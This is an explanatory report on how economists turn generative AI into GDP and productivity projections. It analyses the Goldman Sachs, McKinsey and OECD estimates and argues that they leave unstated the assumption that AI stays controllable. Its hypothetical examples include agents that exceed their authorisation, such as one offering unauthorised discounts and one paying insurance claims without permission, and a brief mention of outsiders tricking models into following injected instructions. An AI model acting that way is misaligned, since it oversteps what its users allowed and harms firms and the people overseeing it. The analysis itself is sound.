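# Controllability assumptions in generative AI productivity and GDP projections

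## How economists turn AI into a GDP figure

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material on request. Since 2023, banks such as Goldman Sachs, consultancies such as McKinsey, international bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and many academic economists have published projections of how much it will add to productivity and gross domestic product (GDP). The projections vary widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over the next decade.

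Economists argue mostly about how capable AI systems will become and how quickly firms will adopt them. They give much less attention to the controllability assumption, which is that AI systems do what their users intend and that people can notice, stop and undo what goes wrong. Few projections state this assumption, so readers need to know how economists build a projection to find it. Most economists use the same short calculation.

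### Output, productivity and growth

Callen's *Gross Domestic Product* defines GDP as the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it is not counted again. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Statisticians leave out unpaid work at home. They also leave out externalities, which are costs, such as pollution, that fall on people other than those who made the decision. According to an IMF (2017) article, this is because nobody pays a price for them.

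Spending on putting things right is another matter. Kroese (2024), in *GDP in the Future*, points out that $100 adds the same amount to GDP whether it goes on concert tickets or on courtroom litigation. So if an AI system's mistake sends a householder to a lawyer, the lawyer's fee counts as output. (If a firm hires the lawyer, the fee is a cost of production, like the flour, and drops out.)

The projections use two measures of productivity, both defined in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook (*Office of Productivity and Technology*). Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Labour productivity growth is roughly TFP growth, plus a contribution from extra capital per hour, plus a contribution from a more skilled workforce. If a firm doubles its stock of servers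 and each employee then produces more, some of that gain comes from the extra servers rather than from TFP growth. This is why the same AI scenario usually yields a bigger number for labour productivity than for TFP. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts, including the OECD's 2024 estimate for the United States of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 in labour productivity.

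Percentage points are easy to confuse with percent changes. If growth goes from 2% a year to 3%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 50 percent. It is just as easy to confuse a total with an annual rate. When the economist Daron Acemoglu circulated an estimate that AI would raise TFP by at most 0.71%, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warned readers that this was the total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year. The published version of Acemoglu's paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), lowers the total to 0.66%.

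Economists also distinguish a higher level of GDP from faster growth. Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year, and AI makes it 5% larger over ten years than it would have been, then has no further effect. Growth runs about half a percentage point faster for the decade and falls back to 2%, while GDP stays 5% above its old path. If AI instead adds half a point to growth permanently, GDP is about the same as in the first case after ten years, but after thirty it is about 16% above the old path and the gap is still widening. The two cases would look the same in the first ten years of data. Some forecasts combine the two effects. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's 2023 scenario, which Cunningham summarises, has an 18% rise in the level of GDP over ten years and an extra point of growth on top, and output nearly doubles in twenty years.

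### The task-based model

Economists who want to estimate such a gain usually start from tasks rather than whole jobs or industries. In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each done by labour or by capital, and AI counts as capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the model's central rule, which is that firms compare the unit costs of labour and capital for each task and choose the cheaper. As AI improves or its price falls, more tasks shift from labour to capital.

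A projection then takes five steps.

1. List the tasks. Most studies draw on O*NET, a US database of what people in each occupation do. Goldman Sachs covered more than 900 occupations; a study for the European Central Bank covered 16,937 tasks in 220 professions.
2. Judge exposure, which is the share of tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A much-used estimate for the United States is about 20%.
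3. Estimate the share of exposed tasks on which firms will actually adopt AI. The IMF's 2025 study of Europe and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, both use 23%.
4. Estimate the cost saving, the proportional fall in the cost of a task when AI is used. Figures between 25% and 30% are common, and Penn Wharton has the saving climb to 40% over the coming decades.
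5. Weight each saving by the task's share of the economy and add up.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out the most careful recent version of this calculation in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of that task, such as reviewing one contract, so that a firm can use AI on some contracts and not on others. AI may complete an instance itself (automation) or help a worker complete it (augmentation). To a first approximation, this choice doesn't affect aggregate productivity, because only the fall in unit cost enters the calculation.

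The firm's cost comparison is the natural place to find the controllability assumption. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the comparison includes the wage, the rental price of capital, and how productive labor and capital are at the task, but it has no separate term for the chance that the contract review is wrong. An economist can include errors in the productivity figure (a system that gets one review in ten wrong yields nine usable ones for the same money), but must do so before the calculation begins because no later step accounts for them.

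### Hulten's theorem

The rule for step five comes from Hulten (1978), *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*. The productivity gain for the whole economy is a weighted sum of the gains in separate industries, where each industry's weight is its sales divided by the total value of final output. These weights can add up to more than one, because an industry's sales include what it sells to other industries. Better steel-making yields more steel, which yields more machines, which yield more of everything else. To a first approximation, the same sum applies to productivity losses, so a supplier that becomes less productive also reduces its customers' output.

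Economists who study AI apply the theorem to tasks, whose shares add up to one. In words, a small improvement in a task raises aggregate productivity by the improvement times the task's share of GDP. In symbols:

$$d\ln \text{TFP} = \sum_i (\text{GDP share of task } i) \times (\text{cost saving on task } i)$$

The left side is the change in the natural logarithm of TFP, which for small changes approximately equals the proportional change. The saving on the right is an average over the whole task, so it already reflects how much of the task firms do with AI.

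Consider an economy with three tasks.

| Task | Share of GDP | Part of the task done with AI | Cost saving where AI is used | Contribution to TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Keeping accounts | 30% | 20% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Delivering goods | 50% | 0% | none | 0% |

The total saving is 4.5%, so an economy with a GDP of 100 can now make the same things with about 95.5 worth of resources and use the rest to make more. Spread over ten years, this adds a little under half a percentage point to annual growth.

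Korinek and colleagues do the same calculation with realistic numbers. In their middle scenario, at the start of 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, firms use it on 40% of the instances of those tasks, and each use lowers the log of cost by 0.45, a fall of about 36%. They measure tasks as shares of labour's pay, which is 60% of income, so TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP in the same scenario is 8.3% higher by 2030. Most of the difference between the TFP and GDP gains comes from the extra capital that automation attracts.

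### When the theorem holds

Hulten's result is exact only for very small changes, because the formula uses each task's present share of GDP, and that share changes as AI makes the task cheaper. The error is small in the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where the full solution is 0.029 and the formula gives 0.032, but it grows with larger gains. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experimental study of consulting, data analysis and management tasks, multiplies an exposure of 19.9% by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57% to get about 20% over ten years. But a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs a bit over a third of the time for the task, so the cost saving is about 64%, and using that figure in the formula gives about 7%. Measuring the saving in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, gives about 11%. For a productivity gain of 5%,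 the three methods would give almost the same result.

Hulten's formula also treats gains and losses in productivity symmetrically. Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the formula implies, implausibly, that the same percentage fall in productivity would do equal damage in either. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that when other industries cannot easily replace what one industry supplies, a large setback there does more harm than its share of GDP implies, and a large improvement does less good. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, allowing for this raises the estimated loss from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%. An AI failure in a task that everything else depends on would likewise do more harm than the formula predicts.

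The remaining conditions are competitive markets and an efficient equilibrium, in which no rearrangement of people and machines would produce more of one thing without producing less of another. Hulten assumes competitive equilibrium at the outset. Efficiency matters because AI makes some tasks cheaper and also moves workers and capital between tasks. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth the same in every task, so small movements neither add nor lose value, and economists can ignore them and count only the direct saving.

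In an inefficient economy, movements of resources between firms also affect aggregate productivity. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, add a second term to Hulten's formula to account for them. They study markups, the margins that firms charge above cost, and find that the shift of business towards high-markup firms accounts for about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015. They advise caution about the exact figure because they had to impute much of the data, but their result suggests that the term Hulten's formula omits can be as large as the one it includes.

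Externalities also break the efficiency condition, and the basic framework of Baqaee and Farhi leaves them out. Suppose firms in the three-task economy save 3 (out of a GDP of 100) by using AI to write reports, but the reports contain errors that staff at other firms have to sort out, at a cost of 2. The firms that use AI do not bear this cost, so it appears neither in their cost saving nor in the price of a report. The formula still gives a gain of 3 for report-writing, but the true gain is 1. If the cost to other firms is 4, the economy loses 1, yet the firms keep using AI because they still save 3, and the formula still gives a gain of 3.

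The projection's accuracy also depends on who bears the harm. If other firms do, their output falls and GDP eventually reflects the loss, so the projection is wrong even as a forecast of GDP. If households lose privacy or time, GDP need not fall at all, and the projection could be accurate about GDP but a poor guide to whether people are better off.

### Three meanings of "behaving as intended"

The errors in those reports are only one way for an AI system to go wrong.

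Reliability is how often a system's output meets the requirements of the task. For example, a manager asks for a summary of a forty-page supply contract, and the summary gives the notice period as 30 days when the contract gives it as 90. The system did nothing beyond the request, but its output was wrong, and anyone who opens the contract can see the mistake.

Adherence is whether a system pursues the task its users set and stays within the actions they have authorised. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little human input between them. Suppose a firm has an agent chase overdue invoices. The agent writes polite, accurate letters and the money comes in quickly, but each letter offers an unauthorised 15% discount for payment within the week.

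Correctability is whether people can detect, stop and reverse harmful behaviour before the damage spreads. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent cleaning up a firm's supplier records on a Friday night swaps the bank details of two companies with similar names. Most offices would accept one such error in several thousand entries from a clerk. But the payments go out on Saturday, nobody reads the log until Tuesday, and by then the bank cannot recall the transfers.

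A firm can improve one of these without changing the others. A more accurate model would fix the contract summary but not the discounts. A week's hold on payments to any supplier whose bank details had just changed would have saved the money without making the agent more accurate.

### Where failure could enter the formula

Firms that expect problems with AI may decline to use it, which lowers the share of tasks done with AI. If they use it for only 30% of report-writing instead of 50%, that task's contribution falls from 3.0% to 1.8%, and the economy's total gain falls from 4.5% to 3.3%.

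Firms may instead use AI just as widely and pay for its failures, which lowers the cost saving. They spend time and money checking the output (verification cost) and labour repairing or redoing what is wrong (rework). If these reduce the 30% saving on reports by 12 percentage points, the total is again 3.3%. Readers therefore can't tell from a modest headline figure alone whether its author expects firms to avoid AI or to use it and fix the failures.

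The saving could also be negative. Suppose AI seems to make bookkeeping 25% cheaper, but auditors later find errors that cost 35% of the original expense to fix. Using AI then raises the cost of bookkeeping by 10%, and bookkeeping's contribution falls from plus 1.5% to minus 0.6%. This can't happen in the standard model, because firms choose the cheaper method and would return the work to a person. A negative saving can last only where firms misjudge their costs, perhaps because the errors appear long after the saving.

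The current formula omits costs to outsiders. An economist has to subtract them separately, and their size can't be estimated, even roughly, from the three-task table.

Rare, large losses are missing for a different reason. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI failure that destroys 20% of that year's GDP. On average, this costs 0.2% of GDP a year, but nine decades out of ten would pass without such a failure, and one would almost certainly not occur during a workplace experiment lasting a few weeks. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks first among the forces their framework leaves out.

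Unreliable output will mostly lead to checking and repair. Failures of adherence and correctability are more likely to affect outsiders or grow into large losses, and the formula has no term for either outcome.

### The headline estimates

The best-known projections use different units, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The OECD projects that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to growth each year, which builds up to somewhere between 2.5% and 6% over ten years. That is roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's ten-year total of 0.66%. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also give an annual figure, while the IMF gives a total for only five years. Apart from the figures of Acemoglu and of Korinek and colleagues, the estimates here appear in Cunningham's collection.

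| Estimate | Headline figure | Unit | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | just under 1.5 | percentage points a year, US labour productivity growth | ten years after widespread adoption |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% | level of world GDP | ten years |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 0.1 to 0.6 | percentage points a year, labour productivity growth | to 2040 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 (median) | percentage points a year, TFP growth | ten years |
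| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | percentage points a year, US TFP growth | ten years |
| OECD, 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 | percentage points a year, labour productivity growth in highly exposed G7 countries | ten years |
| Acemoglu | at most 0.66% | level of US TFP | ten years |
| IMF, 2025 | about 1% | level of productivity in Europe | five years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% | level of US productivity and GDP | to 2035 |
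| Korinek and colleagues | 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%, by scenario | level of US GDP | to 2030 |

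## Goldman Sachs and McKinsey: gains if the technology performs as promised

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey published two of the best-known figures within three months of each other in 2023. Both estimated how much the economy would gain if generative AI worked well enough to deliver the gains, without claiming to know that it would.

There is a good case for working this way. Economists have data on jobs, wages and the effects of earlier technologies. They have no special knowledge of whether an AI system will follow its instructions in 2030, and a guess about that would only blur the part they do know about. A reader with a view on the technology can supply the rest:

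$$\text{expected gain} = p \times G_{\text{works}} + (1-p) \times G_{\text{fails}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the technology works as promised, and the two *G*s are the gains if it does and if it doesn't. If *p* is 60% and the gain is Goldman's 1.5 percentage points a year if AI works and 0.3 points if it doesn't, the expected gain is about 1.0 point a year. If failure would instead mean a loss of 0.5 points a year, the expected gain is 0.7 points.

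A conditional estimate gives only the size of the gain if AI works. It is useful as long as the economist defines "works", because nobody can assign a probability to an undefined condition.

### What Goldman Sachs counted

In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in the O*NET database. O*NET also rates the difficulty of tasks from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could do tasks rated up to 4. In data analysis, a level-4 task is working out the interest cost of financing a new building, and a level-6 task is analysing the cost of medical care for all US hospitals. They ruled out occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical work.

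After weighting tasks by importance and complexity, Goldman Sachs's economists estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work. The share was 46% in office and administrative support and 44% in law, but only 6% in construction. Their global estimate was 18%.

Two of the 13 activities, monitoring processes and evaluating information for compliance with standards, are forms of checking. The estimate therefore counts checking as work AI can take over, like drafting or scheduling.

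To get from tasks to jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half of the weighted tasks are exposed, help workers in jobs where 10% to 49% are, and have no effect on the rest. This puts 7% of US workers in the first group, 63% in the second and 30% in the third. They introduced these cut-offs "for illustration", but a few pages later the 7% is one of the "key findings" that go into the productivity estimate.

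### How the three channels add up

The estimate of about 1.5 points a year is the sum of three effects: the labour saved when AI replaces workers, the output of those workers in their next jobs, and the higher productivity of workers who keep their jobs and use AI.

If AI takes over seven jobs in an economy of 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, the economy still produces 100 units with 93 workers, so output per worker rises by 7.5%. Hatzius and colleagues assume that most displaced workers find other jobs that are only slightly less productive. If all seven do, and produce 0.9 units each, total output is 106.3 units from 100 people. Spread over ten years, that gain adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

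More of the projected gain comes from workers who keep their jobs. Without any displacement, the gain is still 1.3 percentage points a year. Hatzius and colleagues based their estimate for these workers on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Productivity at those firms grew 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median of 2.6.

The two channels depend on the controllability assumption in different ways. In the example, AI makes the seven units that the displaced workers used to make, to the same standard, and nobody checks them. If one of the seven workers has to stay to check the AI's work, output is 105.4 units instead of 106.3, and the economy loses a seventh of the gain from displacement.

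The firm studies provide stronger evidence because they measure productivity at real companies, so their figures already reflect any losses those companies bore from AI mistakes. (Whether this is also true of the newer workplace experiments is a separate question.) But the firm studies cover earlier AI, which mostly classified things and made statistical predictions, and Hatzius and colleagues warn that the results are hard to extrapolate to generative AI. Their examples of what generative AI could automate include answering emails and booking reservations, which allow errors that a loan-scoring program can't make, such as emailing the wrong person.

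Goldman Sachs estimated an average boost of 1.4 percentage points a year over ten years across the countries it covers. Compounded, that is 15%, about twice its headline figure of 7% of global GDP, or almost $7 trillion. The March 2023 text moves from the 1.4-point boost to the 7% figure in a single sentence. In a later article, Goldman Sachs gave two reasons why the net effect should be below 15%. Its forecasts already include some technological progress, so adding all of AI's contribution would count part of it twice, and underlying productivity growth has been slowing.

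### A task is either within reach or it isn't

Hatzius and colleagues called their estimate highly uncertain and varied their assumptions about how difficult a task AI can do, how many workers it displaces, and how long adoption takes.

| Scenario | Extra US labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (up to level 2) | 0.3 |
| Adoption over 30 years | 0.5 |
| Adoption over 20 years | 0.7 |
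| Slightly less powerful AI | 0.8 |
| No workers displaced | 1.3 |
| Baseline (up to level 4, adoption over 10 years) | 1.5 |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 2.4 |
| More workers displaced | 2.4 |
| Much more powerful AI (up to level 6) | 2.9 |

In this model, slower adoption delays the gain but barely changes the total. Ten years at 1.5 points a year, twenty at 0.7 and thirty at 0.5 all come to roughly 15 points. The same is true if firms adopt AI slowly because they are wary of its mistakes.

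The power of AI matters much more. The model assumes that AI can do any task up to a chosen level of difficulty, and that people carry on doing the harder ones as before. None of the nine scenarios includes a system that calculates the interest cost of the building but gets it wrong one time in twenty.

The "slightly less powerful AI" row can reasonably account for mistakes that firms notice quickly. If AI keeps getting level-4 tasks wrong, it arguably can't do them, and firms will hand the work back to a person. But the row doesn't account for mistakes that firms don't notice. It assumes a person calculates the interest correctly, when in fact the firm uses the AI's wrong figure, perhaps for years. The lowest row in the table is plus 0.3, and nothing in the set-up could make it negative.

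The reply doesn't work for adherence. One of the level-4 tasks in the Goldman appendix is evaluating a complicated insurance claim. If a system evaluates the claim correctly and then pays it without authorisation, it is still fully capable by the O*NET scale. Making the system more powerful moves it down the table towards 2.9 points, even though with the same fault it could then pay out far more before anyone stopped it.

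### What the promise covers

Hatzius and colleagues say five times in sixteen pages that the gains follow if generative AI "delivers on its promise", or on its "promised capabilities". This condition could be read broadly, so that a system that pays insurance claims without permission has not delivered on its promise. The estimate would then not apply to that system, and Goldman would have made no mistake.

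The text around the condition suggests a narrower reading, though. Goldman says the impact will depend on AI's capability and the adoption timeline, and it varies both, along with displacement. On this reading, the promise is that AI can do tasks up to level 4. Few people in 2026 would doubt that leading systems can work out the interest on a building loan, so the narrow condition is close to being met. Nobody can say whether the broad condition is, because Goldman never specified how often the systems may be wrong or what happens when they exceed their instructions.

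This is a gap in otherwise transparent work. Readers who think AI will stall at level 2 can find 0.3 in the table, but there is no figure for those who think AI will be very capable and somewhat careless. Inputs of this kind can determine the result. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, for example, compares Acemoglu's low estimate with the higher one of Aghion and Bunel, who use the same formula with different assumptions.

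To its credit, Goldman seemed to take the condition seriously in 2023. Hatzius and colleagues judged capability and adoption too uncertain to include their findings in the bank's baseline economic forecasts.

### From condition to forecast

Goldman Sachs later included the findings in its forecasts. It predicted that AI would start to have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and would add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034, compared with an average of 0.3 points in other developed markets. The forecast rests on the earlier finding that AI could eventually automate about a quarter of work in advanced economies.

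Goldman Sachs explains the drop from 1.5 points to 0.4 mainly by slow adoption, double counting and slowing underlying growth. It also mentions regulatory barriers and the "well-documented limitations" of current models. It uses those limitations to argue against predictions of superintelligence, and subtracts nothing for the damage they might cause when the models are used.

Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) projects productivity growth of about 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s. Growth could be higher if firms adopt AI faster than expected, or if current breakthroughs lead to artificial general intelligence, which might make human input in knowledge work redundant. It could be lower if investment in AI disappoints, if population growth slows more abruptly, or if science and technology advance more slowly. Here too, rapid improvement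 in AI is treated only as a source of higher growth, even if people no longer take part in the work and would presumably find it harder to see what the systems were doing.

The evidence so far is thin. In March 2026, Ronnie Walker, a senior economist at Goldman Sachs, still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Companies that quantified their gains on particular tasks reported a median improvement of around 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. But only 10% of S&P 500 companies gave such a figure, and only 1% quantified the effect on earnings. A company whose AI project went badly has little reason to quantify the result for investors, so the 30% probably overstates the typical gain.

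This doesn't refute the 2023 estimate. Goldman's ten years of faster growth start when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, and fewer than 20% of US establishments were using AI, according to the Census data that Lichtenberg cites. The booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after each was invented. Slow adoption is enough to explain the missing effect, whether or not errors also contribute. But an estimate that starts so late is hard to test, and Goldman has since relied on it more. In 2026 its baseline forecast was that AI would eventually displace 6% to 7% of workers, or about 11 million jobs. Goldman may have better grounds for that figure now, but it is very close to the 7% that Goldman derived from illustrative cut-offs in 2023.

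In October, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a more cautious view from the bank. A peak in 2026 is hard to reconcile with productivity gains that only become measurable in 2027. The most likely explanation is that much of the present boost comes from spending on AI, such as building data centres, which adds to GDP whether or not the systems later do useful work.

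### McKinsey's use cases

In June 2023 McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add the equivalent of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. To reach this figure, its researchers listed 63 use cases, meaning specific applications with a measurable result, such as drafting replies for customer service staff. They then estimated what each would be worth to companies through lower costs or higher revenue.

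A use case can be valuable to a company without adding to GDP. If one insurer uses AI to write better advertisements and wins customers from another, the first insurer gains, but the country may produce no more insurance than before. Use cases also describe applications that work, without giving a failure rate.

McKinsey therefore ran a separate analysis of work activities, closer to Goldman's. It compared what each activity requires with what technology can do, and concluded that generative AI and other existing technologies could in principle automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of employees' time. It then estimated how long this would take, allowing time for a company to build a system for each activity, for the system to become cheaper than the worker, and for other companies to adopt it. In its projections, half of today's work activities are automated at some point between 2030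 and 2060.

This second analysis produced the growth figure of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to 2040. The figure varies within that range depending on how fast AI is adopted and whether workers whose time it frees up move on to other productive work. McKinsey added more broadly that generative AI could contribute substantially to growth if society manages "worker transitions and other risks".

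The report discusses those other risks, including biased output, breaches of privacy and copyright, security problems, and answers that change from one attempt to the next. Some are failures of reliability, but the security problems include something closer to a failure of adherence, since an outsider can trick a model into following instructions that its user never gave. The report does not carry these risks into its growth estimates explicitly. They may slow adoption and push growth towards the 0.1 end of the range, but McKinsey gives no way of telling how much of the gap between 0.1 and 0.6 is due to them.

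### Agents, robots and the price of supervision

By November 2025 McKinsey was writing about systems that act with much less human input, which made the cost of monitoring them harder to leave out. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar et al., 2025) estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, 44% through agents and 13% through robots. It uses "agents" to mean any machine that does nonphysical work. The 57% includes hours that could be automated only with technology that has so far worked only in a laboratory.

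They also estimate that agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030. For each occupation, they multiply the number of workers by their pay and by the share of hours they expect employers to automate by 2030. The average share is 27%, which implies a total wage bill of a little under $11 trillion.

The $2.9 trillion is thus the pay for the automated hours. Yee and colleagues don't subtract the cost of the AI or of the people who oversee it, though they insist throughout that such people are necessary. Even in the most automatable jobs, they write, people will have to guide, supervise and verify, and companies are already hiring staff to validate what the machines produce. This work is new, so it doesn't appear in the 2024 wage data behind the estimate.

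The cost of supervising automated work could reduce the gains substantially. If every ten automated hours required one hour of supervision at the same pay, the $2.9 trillion would fall to about $2.6 trillion. If they required two hours at 50% higher pay, it would fall to about $2 trillion.

Yee and colleagues can fairly reply that they describe McKinsey's figure as the resources automation could release for other uses, and say that the effect on GDP is beyond their scope. But one of those uses could be checking the AI. If an accountant stops preparing accounts and spends all the saved time checking the AI's version, that time still counts as released resources by this measure, even though the firm is no better off.

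Some of the company examples in the same report are better because they measure the savings left after counting people's work. A regional bank used agents to rewrite old banking software. Each developer worked with 15 to 20 agents and corrected their output, and early results showed code accuracy of up to 70%. The bank expects to save up to half of the human hours, which should already account for the time spent on corrections. At a drug company, AI cut the time that staff spent on first drafts of clinical reports by nearly 60%, and errors fell by about half, so AI can also make work more reliable. A consultancy chose to publish these examples, so they are probably better than average. Still, they show that companies can measure savings after supervision, although the national total uses no such figure.

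Goldman's gains depended on the technology performing as promised, whereas those projected by Yee and colleagues depend mainly on employers preparing their staff and redesigning whole workflows instead of single tasks. They advise managers to keep enough oversight to control the risks without limiting efficiency, and they warn that staying accountable may get harder as automation reduces direct control. They therefore recognise that oversight can reduce efficiency, but the $2.9 trillion figure does not show by how much.

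### What happens to the condition when others quote the figure

The defence that these estimates are conditional holds for the original reports. Goldman and McKinsey both wrote "could" and "if" many times, and nobody who reads the reports in full will mistake the estimates for promises. But most people encounter the figures elsewhere, where the defence holds only if whoever cites them also states the condition.

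The qualification on McKinsey's estimate of trillions of dollars began to weaken in the company's own announcement of the report, which said its researchers "project that generative AI can add" this amount and did not mention worker transitions or other risks. TechInformed's *Generative AI could allow for trillions of dollars worth of productivity gains* also used "can add" in its opening sentence. Gordon and Murray (2023), in *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy*, kept the "could", but their headline gave only the top of the range.

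Not all accounts of the 2025 figures kept McKinsey's qualifications. Robotics and Automation News (2025) kept the words "in theory" and explained that McKinsey was not forecasting job losses. McKinsey (2025) repeated the $2.9 trillion figure in a newsletter, along with the condition about redesigning workflows. But Eagle Forum's *The Replacements* says that AI and robots can already do over half of the work that Americans are paid for. It mentions the workflow condition two paragraphs later, but still presents a theoretical estimate that includes laboratory technology as a statement about what machines can do today.

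Half a dozen examples can't show how often this happens, and the economists aren't to blame for careless quotation, but they could have stated their condition more precisely. These articles repeat provisos about workflows and theoretical potential because McKinsey stated those plainly. None repeats a proviso about AI that makes costly mistakes or exceeds its instructions, and the reports hardly contained one. "If it delivers on its promise" is so vague that summaries leave it out. "If checking and correcting the output takes less than a tenth of the time saved" would have been easier to quote, and companies could have measured whether it was true.

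## The OECD and the IMF: failure reflected in slow adoption and protected jobs

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey left readers to judge whether AI would work. Papers by economists at the OECD and the IMF suggest another way to account for its failures, by looking at where people decline to use it. Firms drop software that costs more than it saves, and few passengers would board an aircraft with an empty cockpit. A forecast of slow adoption, with people still in charge of high-stakes jobs, would then already include the effects of AI's failures, and subtracting them again would count them twice.

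### Why firms would weed out bad uses

Take an insurer that is considering three uses of AI, with yearly amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Use | Saving before errors | Cost of errors to the insurer | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Summarising claims | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Deciding claims | 35 | 60 | −25 |

After a trial, the insurer uses AI for the first two and leaves the decisions to its staff. It gains 55. In symbols, if *s* is the saving on a use before errors and *e* is the cost of errors that the firm expects to bear, then

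$$\text{gain} = \sum_{i:\; s_i > e_i} (s_i - e_i)$$

Errors thus lower both adoption and the saving on each remaining use. An economist who correctly predicts that the insurer will adopt only two uses, but counts the savings before errors, gets 70 instead of 55. So the adoption argument also depends on the assumption that the saving on tasks where firms use AI is already net of mistakes.

The argument is attractive mainly because firms know more than economists do about how these systems perform. Economists at the OECD and the IMF can't say how often a claims system misreads a policy, but the insurer using it can find out in a month. The argument also covers the capable but careless system, which Goldman's scenarios left out. An insurer that loses money on unauthorised payouts stops using the system for claims, so adoption falls even though capability hasn't.

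### How the OECD reaches its estimate

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, produced the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for US TFP growth. They work sector by sector and multiply three numbers:

$$\text{sector gain} = \text{task-level gain} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{adoption}$$

The task-level gain is 30%. Exposure comes from ratings of O*NET tasks by Eloundou and colleagues, who count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. The baseline covers what models could do in 2023, and a broader measure adds what they could do with software built around them. Adoption after ten years is either 23% or 40%. In finance, where baseline exposure averages 48% across countries, the lower adoption rate gives 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.23, or a gain of 3.3% over the decade.

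The 30% comes from workplace and laboratory experiments, which OECD economists reviewed in a companion paper, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity, Distribution and Growth* (2024). Measured gains ranged from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) average the three most precise estimates because experiments may not be a good guide to the effects of AI when firms use it on a larger scale. They call this choice conservative, which it is compared with the coding result, but they don't set aside any part of the discount for errors.

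Another choice works in the opposite direction, making the estimate about two-thirds larger. The OECD team treats the 30% as a saving on both labour and capital, since a programmer who finishes sooner also frees a computer and a desk. If the saving applied only to labour, which accounts for 60% of income, it would be 18% of total cost.

Filippucci and colleagues use a multi-sector model to estimate the economy-wide gain, rather than simply weighting each sector's gain by its share of GDP, as Hulten's theorem suggests. The model adds two effects. Cheaper output in one sector lowers costs in the sectors that buy from it. But sectors that improve quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy, so slower ones weigh more heavily in the average, an effect economists call Baumol's growth disease. In US computer and electronics manufacturing, TFP rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007 while the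 sector's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, according to Filippucci, Gal and Schief's 2025 slides on *Miracle or Myth?*. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper and clients don't want much more of it, law firms' share of the economy will shrink in a similar way.

The simple multiplication still gets close to the published range. It gives 2.4% over ten years with 35% of tasks exposed and 23% adoption, and 6% with 50% exposed and 40% adoption. Both exposure figures are round numbers chosen from the ranges the OECD reports across countries. Exposure and adoption therefore account for most of the difference between the low and high estimates.

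The 2024 paper has five scenarios. One raises the task-level gain to 100% in the three most exposed sectors and lowers it to 14% everywhere else, and another adds robots. The smallest task-level gain in any scenario is 14%, so none includes a task on which using AI leaves a firm worse off.

### The later estimates

The OECD team's figures have risen since 2024. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of US TFP growth a year. A later abstract of *Miracle or Myth?*, which himaginary (2025) reproduces in *奇跡か伝説か?*, gives 0.3 to 0.9.

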